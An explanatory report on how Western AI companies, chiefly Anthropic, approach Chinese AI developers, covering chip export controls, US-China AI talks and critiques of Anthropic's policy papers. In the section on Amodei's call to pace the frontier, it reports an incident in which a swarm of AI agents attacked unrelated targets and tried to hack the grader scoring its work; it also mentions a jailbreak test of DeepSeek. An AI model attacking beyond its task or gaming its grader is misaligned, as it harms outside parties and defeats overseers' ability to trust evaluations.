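# How Western AI Companies Differ on Engaging Chinese AI Developers

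## The companies, the chip controls and the official talks

Western AI companies disagree about how to deal with China, home of their strongest foreign competitors. Some have called for scientists in the US and China to work together on AI safety, some lobby the US government to keep advanced chips out of China and preserve an American lead, and several do both. The disagreement became more pressing in 2026, when the US and China opened official talks on AI risks and the US tightened its chip rules in the same months.

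### The companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. It makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written at length about China. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London and makes Gemini. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, rents out computing power and trains its own models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became important in AI through its Llama models, which it let outsiders download. Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of Grok. Mistral, based in Paris, is the only non-American company of the seven.

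On the Chinese side, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones in mathematics and programming. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family, which developers around the world adapt for their own products. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. The US government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

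### Compute, export controls, distillation and open weights

DeepSeek's rise gives an example of each of the technical terms in the dispute.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that a developer needs to train and run AI models. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, the model on which R1 is built, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The chip-hours exclude experiments before the final training run.

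Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries or firms, or require a license for it. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip that did AI arithmetic as fast as the barred H100 but complied with the rules because it passed data between chips more slowly. A year later the department barred the H800 too.

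Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released several smaller models from Alibaba and Meta that it had retrained on about 800,000 samples, most generated by R1. This was uncontroversial because DeepSeek owned the stronger model. The dispute is over American labs' accusation that Chinese developers distill the labs' models without permission.

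An open-weight model, such as R1, is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. News reports often call these models "open-source", though the training data usually stays private. Once people have copied the parameters, the developer can't take them back or enforce safeguards on them, which can be dangerous or useful depending on who is using the copy. It was useful to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's attempts to use them in its defence, so the team turned to an open Chinese model, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

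Most American frontier models are closed, while Chinese developers have sought wide adoption of cheaper, open ones, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The split isn't fixed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the US needed more open models to counter China's.

### Four parts of a stance on China

Commentators tend to place companies on a single scale from hawkish to cooperative. That hides at least four separate choices:

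- what the company asks governments to do about chips
- whom it lets use its products
- whether its staff talk to Chinese experts
- what international agreement it supports

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China, and both have said that the United States has a national security imperative to protect its lead, ABC News reported. Both have also called for cooperation with China on safety. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asks Washington to keep its chip restrictions and, in the same argument, says that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

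On September 23, about ten days after that essay appeared, Amodei and Altman both addressed the Security Council. By Roytburg's account, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Both men want China in an international arrangement while their companies keep Chinese customers out. These positions are compatible, just as a country can negotiate arms control with another country to which it won't sell arms, but a Chinese official may still be suspicious of the combination.

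Wanting to sell chips to China is a commercial position and doesn't commit anyone to a safety agreement. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) contrasts his position with Anthropic's. Huang also played down the danger that Anthropic uses to justify the controls.

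Diplomats use the term "Track II dialogue" for talks between experts or company employees from different countries who do not speak for their governments. A researcher can attend such talks even while their employer lobbies Congress for stricter chip rules.

The evidence also differs from one choice to the next. A company decides who its customers are and whom its employees may meet, so its conduct on those choices can be checked against its statements. Only governments can restrict chips or sign agreements, so a company's position on those consists of statements and lobbying. Calling for an international agreement requires little of a company before negotiations begin, whereas turning away paying customers loses it revenue immediately. Open weights complicate the second choice, because a company that publishes a model has little control over who uses it. Mistral, for example, could still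 have Chinese users even if it refused every Chinese customer.

### The talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and no second round followed. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former US officials said in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that the talks could serve American interests by giving Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

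The talks began in September among trade officials. Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI, under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under that mechanism, but the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva. The mechanism also covers tariffs, so either side can use AI risk to bargain over tariffs, or tariffs to bargain over AI risk. Roytburg wrote that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests for the visit.

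Trump opposed guardrails in public throughout. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On September 24, hours before he received Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He argued that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Later that day, Xi stood next to him and spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

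The visit nonetheless produced an agreement between the two governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. It said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for the technology. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two items together, seventh of eight, but calls them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

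How useful the channel is depends on details that neither government gave. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Before the visit, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that the two leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The September outcome probably meets that lower standard, unless Trump's public remarks count against it.

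On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global AI rules at the summit.

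The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is best treated as a shared statement of principle, known mainly from one American official. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were likely to meet for the fourth time that year in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

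### The chip rules

Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen left the dispute over AI chips unresolved, as Ng observed in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). A new US rule that Rhodium Group calls the biggest technology control of Trump's second term took effect the same day. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but according to the BIS announcement (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The Treasury, under Bessent, also leads the AI talks with Beijing.

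The rule addresses remote access. Earlier controls dealt mainly with where a chip physically went, so a Chinese developer could rent time on Nvidia chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing any. Under the new rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

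"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H800 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. The cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 would score more than two and a half times the limit. Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading customers across several sites.

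Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers that meet certain conditions. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The bureau is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

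The controls still allow some direct sales. Rhodium Group describes export licences for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, as one of the openings that a stricter policy would roll back. Smuggling is another route to the chips. On November 23 the Commerce Department blacklisted seven entities in South-East Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

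Rhodium Group estimated how different policies would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. If Trump takes a transactional line and lets Chinese firms rent from the big American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at seven to one in 2027. By 2030 it falls to five to one, or to three to one if China succeeds in scaling up its own chip production. If Washington enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and also withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio reaches twelve to one in 2027. By 2030 it is seventeen to one if Chinese production grows slowly and five to one if it grows fast. The 2030 ratio is therefore the same under loose controls with weak Chinese production as under strict controls with strong Chinese production. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely. These are scenarios, and the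 2030 figures rest on guesses about Chinese factories.

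## Anthropic's published case for staying ahead of China, 2024 to June 2026

Anthropic wants democracies to build the most powerful AI systems first, and it wants the US government to keep advanced chips from China so that they can. Amodei and the company made this argument in five documents between October 2024 and June 2026. Their aim barely changed, but they called for denying China more things and gave more reasons for doing so.

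### From a coalition to a buffer

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that AI could do. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature. He saw no such tendency towards democracy or peace, because both sides in a conflict can use the technology, and propaganda and surveillance suit autocrats. He therefore argued that democracies needed to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived.

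Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to stop competing and take the same offer. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against America's security interests, regardless of its ethics.

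DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 cast doubt on the plan, because there seemed little point in denying China chips if a Chinese company could nearly match American models for a few million dollars. About a week later, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's costs fit the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and he counted another factor of two because DeepSeek's V3 was weaker than the best American models of the year before. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models, which had cost tens of millions of dollars. The roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reported was no lower than that.

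He added that companies spend such savings on a smarter model, so the demand for chips keeps rising. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to take millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, he thought the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China lacked them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the American lead might last because AI would help to build better AI. Smuggling at that scale didn't worry him much, because someone can hide $1 billion of chips, about what DeepSeek reportedly had, but hiding even $10 billion is hard.

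Amodei tied the argument more fully to safety the following month, in an interview with Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States slowed down to make its systems safe, China would overtake it, but if the two raced neck and neck, neither would have time for caution. Export controls would ease this dilemma by holding China back, so the United States wouldn't have to gain its whole lead by going faster. With a two-year lead, he said, it could spend six months on safety and still be ahead, but he thought a longer lead was not feasible.

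In the same interview, he was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation with China but thought "we should try", probably through contacts between researchers. He said only very strong evidence of danger would persuade two rival powers to pause. In the long run, he wanted the United States to negotiate some form of international governance from a position of strength.

He said he was "less immediately concerned" about Chinese firms renting chips from Western cloud companies, because the provider could cut a customer off at once. When asked whether DeepSeek had distilled an OpenAI model, he said he couldn't tell. But by May 2026, Anthropic was treating both rented chips and distillation as main reasons why Chinese labs kept up.

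In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies came second, followed by non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. He opposed selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to China. He said that justifying such sales as a way to spread American technology was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

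He now described the six months from the interview as a "buffer" that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He thought no other kind of slowdown was possible, because autocracies would keep going if companies in democracies stopped, and nobody could enforce an agreement. (By September he was calling for pacing.) He remained sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thought biological weapons might be an exception because dictatorships don't want large bioterrorist attacks either. In a footnote he conceded that denying China chips could delay it by no more than a few years, after which it would make its own.

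### The May 2026 paper: compute and the Chinese labs

Anthropic published *2028* on May 14, 2026, the month of Trump and Xi's Beijing summit. It is the most detailed of the five documents and the only one the company published as its own. Anthropic describes a contest on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability through the economic upheaval. It considers intelligence the most important front and compute the deciding factor in it.

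For more than a decade, models have improved as developers used more compute, and Anthropic attributes most of the improvement to compute alone. A company also needs compute to serve its customers. Anthropic argues that compute matters even if Chinese engineers find cleverer methods, because researchers find such methods by running experiments, which also take compute, and because a better method multiplies the value of whatever chips a lab already has. As AI does more of the research, a lab with more chips will in effect have more researchers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly treated AI systems as virtual employees whose number depends on a country's compute.

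The first of Anthropic's two main figures for the size of the American advantage is that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These numbers match the high case in Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire took the performance of each company's chips from its public roadmap and multiplied it by an estimate of how many it would make. His high case assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His median case assumes half as many, which gives less than 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic thus chose the estimate more favorable to Huawei, but that estimate covers only Huawei's production and leaves out the chips that Chinese firms import, smuggle or rent.

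The second figure is that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions. Anthropic attributes this to "one study", which it does not name in the text. Other estimates are similar or higher. RAND put the ratio at roughly ten to one in May 2025, and Rhodium Group's strictest scenario puts it at twelve to one in 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated 21 to 49 times for chips made in 2026, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. The estimates probably differ largely because they count different things, since America's lead can be larger in a single year's new chips than in all the chips that each country's companies can use.

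National totals also don't show how much compute the best Chinese lab can gather in one place. McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips in 2026 and four Chinese companies split them equally, each could build a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest one operating when he wrote.

Anthropic is least convincing when it predicts that Chinese chipmakers will stay behind. It sees "little evidence" that China's push for self-sufficiency will challenge American and allied leadership. A month later, *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, reported that Chinese chipmakers were expanding production far faster than US policymakers had expected. They were using older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and which the controls still let them obtain. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was developing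 a five-nanometre process, although McGuire had described it as stuck at seven nanometres, which makes weaker chips. The new process costs far more than the Taiwanese equivalent, but it could let Huawei make near-frontier chips in large numbers without foreign permission. These findings weaken Anthropic's forecast, though they support its request for tighter rules on the older machines.

Anthropic estimates that Chinese models are "at least several months" behind, a smaller gap than America's large lead in compute would suggest if compute were decisive. It attributes this to world-class talent at Chinese labs and to two leaks.

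One leak is access to American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. The other is distillation, which Anthropic says Chinese labs carry out through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who say the shortage of chips is their main constraint. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

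The executives' statements are good evidence that the controls hurt. But they don't establish how much of the remaining closeness comes from the leaks and how much from skill, and the paper has no estimate of either. Closing the leaks will widen the gap only to the extent that they explain why it is small. A month after the paper, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, had impressed Silicon Valley by matching models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps by itself. Opus 4.8 may not have been Anthropic's best model, since the company had released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But because GLM-5.2 is open, it also counts against the paper's remark that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open models.

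### Two scenarios and three requests

Anthropic then describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the leaks. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China gets the capabilities of a new American model only in 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell abroad only to a small group of autocracies. Democracies write the rules for AI, and Washington has enough leverage to draw Beijing into cooperation.

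In the second scenario, the leaks have stayed open and Washington has loosened its chip rules. Chinese models trail by a few months, but Beijing has spread them through its economy and armed forces faster than the United States has. Because American chips meet much of China's own demand, Huawei and Alibaba can export older Chinese chips and build cheap data centres across poorer countries. Chinese military hackers gain more access to foreign infrastructure. In the post introducing the paper, Anthropic writes of China "even overtaking America" in this scenario, but the paper describes Chinese models as still slightly weaker. The gap in model quality is similar to that of May 2026, but the outcome is bad because two more years of progress have made the models far more dangerous and China uses them more widely.

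The loosening in the second scenario had already begun in January 2026, when BIS started to allow case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of the H200. IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could let through as many as a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture for itself that year.

The paper doesn't derive the figure of 12 to 24 months, but Amodei's earlier numbers allow a rough check. Suppose that a Chinese lab has one-eleventh of an American lab's compute, that better methods make compute four times as effective each year, and that both labs learn the methods at once. If the Chinese lab's compute stays flat, the time *t* it needs to reach the American lab's present level is given by

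4^*t* = 11, so *t* ≈ 1.7 years, or about 21 months.

If its compute instead grows 4.2-fold a year, McGuire's figure for the growth of frontier training runs since 2018, the equation becomes

(4 × 4.2)^*t* = 11, so *t* ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

On these assumptions, an 11-fold advantage only produces the lead Anthropic wants if the controls also slow the growth of Chinese compute, or if American labs keep their best methods to themselves. Anthropic in effect asks for both.

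It makes three policy requests:

1. Close the remaining routes to compute: smuggled chips, data centres outside China, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. This includes larger budgets for enforcement.
2. Restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation. Congress could make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and the government could make it easier for American labs to share information about them.
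3. Promote exports of American AI to the rest of the world, so that Chinese companies don't get there first with cheaper systems.

The BIS rule of November 2026 did much of what Anthropic asks for on overseas data centres in its first request. In its third request, Anthropic adopts a Trump administration policy. Amodei had mocked the idea of spreading America's "tech stack" when people used it to justify selling chips to China, but selling to other countries is consistent with his position.

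### Safety as a reason for the lead

Anthropic gives safety as one reason for wanting to stay ahead of China, alongside military power and the danger of automated repression. It argues that if Chinese labs are close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

It also argues that Chinese labs take less care. It says, without giving a source, that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is a fair criticism of the labs' transparency but weaker evidence of what they do in private, since a lab that publishes nothing may still have run tests or had others run them. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, reported that the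 state research institute CAICT had evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and found serious risks, but that CAICT's reports anonymise most of the results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them, while compliance elsewhere was "patchy".

Anthropic also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards, and found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This is a direct measurement, but it covers one model and one technique, and R1-0528 was about a year old when Anthropic published. Anthropic adds that an independent assessment in April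 2026 found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which refused requests about such weapons far less often than American frontier models did.

In a short passage, Anthropic favours safety dialogue with Chinese AI experts "when possible", and says both countries have an interest in identifying and preparing for shared dangers. It claims that the prospects for engagement "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", because a lead increases American influence over safety in China and elsewhere. It cites no past negotiation in support. Anthropic's chip policy and its offer to talk fit together because it sees dialogue as depending partly on the US staying ahead.

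In his earlier writing, Amodei wanted the lead partly so that labs could use six months of a two-year margin for safety. The paper leaves this idea out. In its good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, and Anthropic never says how much of it American labs should give up for safety.

### Jeffrey Ding's objections

About two weeks after the paper appeared, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized it in his newsletter, ChinAI. He compared Anthropic's policy writing to religious dogma and disputed seven of its assumptions.

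Ding first pointed out that in January 2025 Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while the paper was built around 2028. Ding had worked on AI governance since 2017 and had heard throughout that time that human-level AI was two years away.

He is right that the date moved by about as much time as had passed, but it stayed within the range Amodei had given. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei put the critical period at 2026, 2027 or, at the latest, 2030, and in January 2026 he gave only "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one or two years. Amodei could be a year or two early and still be right about what is coming, because the technology advanced a great deal while the date slipped. By January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

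Ding's view of chip controls depends on how soon AI changes the balance of power. Like Nvidia's Huang, he worries that controls will speed up China's move to its own chips, and he adds that supply chains may shift so that later controls don't work. If AI changes the balance of power within two years, these effects hardly matter, but over ten years or more they could outweigh the benefit of controls. Amodei told Schneider that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he argues that China is determined to build its own industry whatever America sells it, so selling chips would only help it in the meantime, and he says he would refuse to sell even if powerful AI were much further off. Both men think controls would hold China back for a limited number of years, but they disagree about whether AI will change the balance of power in that time and whether controls make China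 catch up sooner.

Ding's second objection is to Anthropic's claim that a government can field a new AI capability for targeting or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied the spread of more than ten general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout an economy. He found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and that its main effects were in communications, transport and logistics. The support for "weeks" comes from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

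He also doubts the second scenario's assumption that China would adopt AI faster than America. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military work. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) draws on Ding's work to argue that using a technology well matters more than inventing it first. It also rejects the idea of superintelligence, though Ding's argument doesn't depend on rejecting it.

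Ding has the better evidence on armed forces as a whole. Amodei himself wrote in January 2026 that many of the effects of powerful AI might come a few years after the technology. Anthropic has a stronger case on software, where using a new model doesn't require re-equipping an army. With Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. A state could presumably start using such a model for attacks about as quickly. Ding replies that the Firefox work showed that many systems are already fairly well defended, and he isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

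The bigger gap in Ding's case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. He gives it one short passage, about an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and the engineers' main job became managing AI agents. Ding concludes that a whole economy or army would need a long time to make such adjustments.

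But AI doesn't have to spread through an economy before it can speed up AI research. It only has to work inside a handful of labs, which already use it more heavily than almost anyone. If it works there, each month of a lead could contain much more progress than before, and a lagging country might face a wide gap before its rival's army had adopted the technology. One reader made a similar objection under Ding's post. The objection doesn't settle the matter in Anthropic's favor, because Chinese labs can also use AI to speed up research and, according to the paper, already use American models to do so. But it does mean that the history of electricity is a poor guide to how fast the models themselves will improve.

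Ding also objects to presenting only two possible futures, American leadership or authoritarian rule. He doubts that repression would take root around the world just because China kept pace in AI, and compares that reasoning to the earlier American hope that the internet would spread democracy by itself. He doesn't think AI divides neatly into an American and a Chinese system either. Perplexity, an American AI search company, offers its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and earlier offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the censorship.

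In Anthropic's defence, it calls the scenarios hypothetical and uses them to show where particular policies might lead. Two extremes can be useful for that, and a reader can imagine points in between, such as the muddled course that Rhodium Group thinks most likely. Anthropic also rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line.

Ding's criticism still holds for what Anthropic's first scenario, the good one, leaves out. Four months earlier, Amodei had named democratic governments and AI companies among the possible abusers of powerful AI, and had warned that several rival powers might each use it to repress their own people. In the first scenario, America has a commanding lead and none of these abuses occurs. The paper also has no scenario in which the two governments agree on limits while neither has a commanding lead.

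### The June 2026 essay

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei set out fuller rules for the coalition he had proposed in 2024. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. He called two bills then before Congress to tighten export controls, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Members would also defend one another against hostile uses of AI, share its economic benefits, and cooperate on the job losses it might cause.

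Amodei's main addition was a call for binding US rules on frontier models, similar to those for aircraft. Outside experts would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Coalition members would coordinate their versions of these rules. This gives the safety half of the argument more substance than it had in May, because the country that gains time from the chip controls would also be legally required to be careful.

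Amodei also described higher stakes in the essay, writing that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He criticised the habit of treating AI as a matter of trade policy aimed at spreading American technology around the world. A month earlier, Anthropic had made promoting American AI exports one of its three requests.

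The coalition would begin with democracies and then admit less similar countries that met its standards, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join". China could in principle join too, which is a third possibility beyond the two in the May paper. But one of the standards is to reject AI-powered repression, and Amodei considers the Chinese government the leading example of it. Until Beijing changed how it governs, the coalition would continue to deny it chips. Amodei's section on geopolitics doesn't mention talks with Chinese experts.

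## Anthropic's call to slow down while widening the American lead

As late as January 2026, Amodei thought a coordinated slowdown was impossible. On September 12, he called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), asking AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The essay also asked Washington to hold China back.

Two developments had changed his mind. One, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. He thought this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

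The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with equally bad aims and better skills could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier lab to act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

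Amodei was also under pressure from inside Anthropic. Earlier that week, employees had warned that AI's current course could end in human extinction, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), a translation and commentary in the French review Le Grand Continent.

Amodei did not propose to halt training. He thought a pause had made little sense when people first suggested it in 2023, because labs could have done nothing useful with the time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from current models. He believed labs could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if they gained an extra year or two before models became critically capable and spent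 it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

### The three steps

The plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order.

Amodei calls the first "embedded evaluators". Each frontier lab would give outside experts, such as the non-profit METR, roughly the same access as its own employees. These experts would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other labs. Puel wrote that no lab had previously committed to such measures alone, but considered them modest. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they would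 let outsiders find out whether a lab that had promised to slow down was doing so.

Next, labs in democratic countries would coordinate to set common safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked. Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He presumably had antitrust law in mind, since competitors who agree to hold back their products closely resemble a cartel.

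Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei added that they would have to take verification seriously. Embedded evaluators are the obvious tool for this, but the Chinese government is unlikely to let METR's staff watch DeepSeek's training runs, and the US government would probably not want Chinese inspectors at Anthropic.

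### The passage on China

Amodei's conditions for China also limit what American labs may do among themselves. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the main condition, that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have "over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slow down more than that, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead".

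Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons at greater length. He argues that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoid those risks, they will be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

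He therefore asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. According to Shultz, he also asked for a crackdown on unauthorised distillation and stronger security at the AI companies. All of these measures would protect or widen the American lead.

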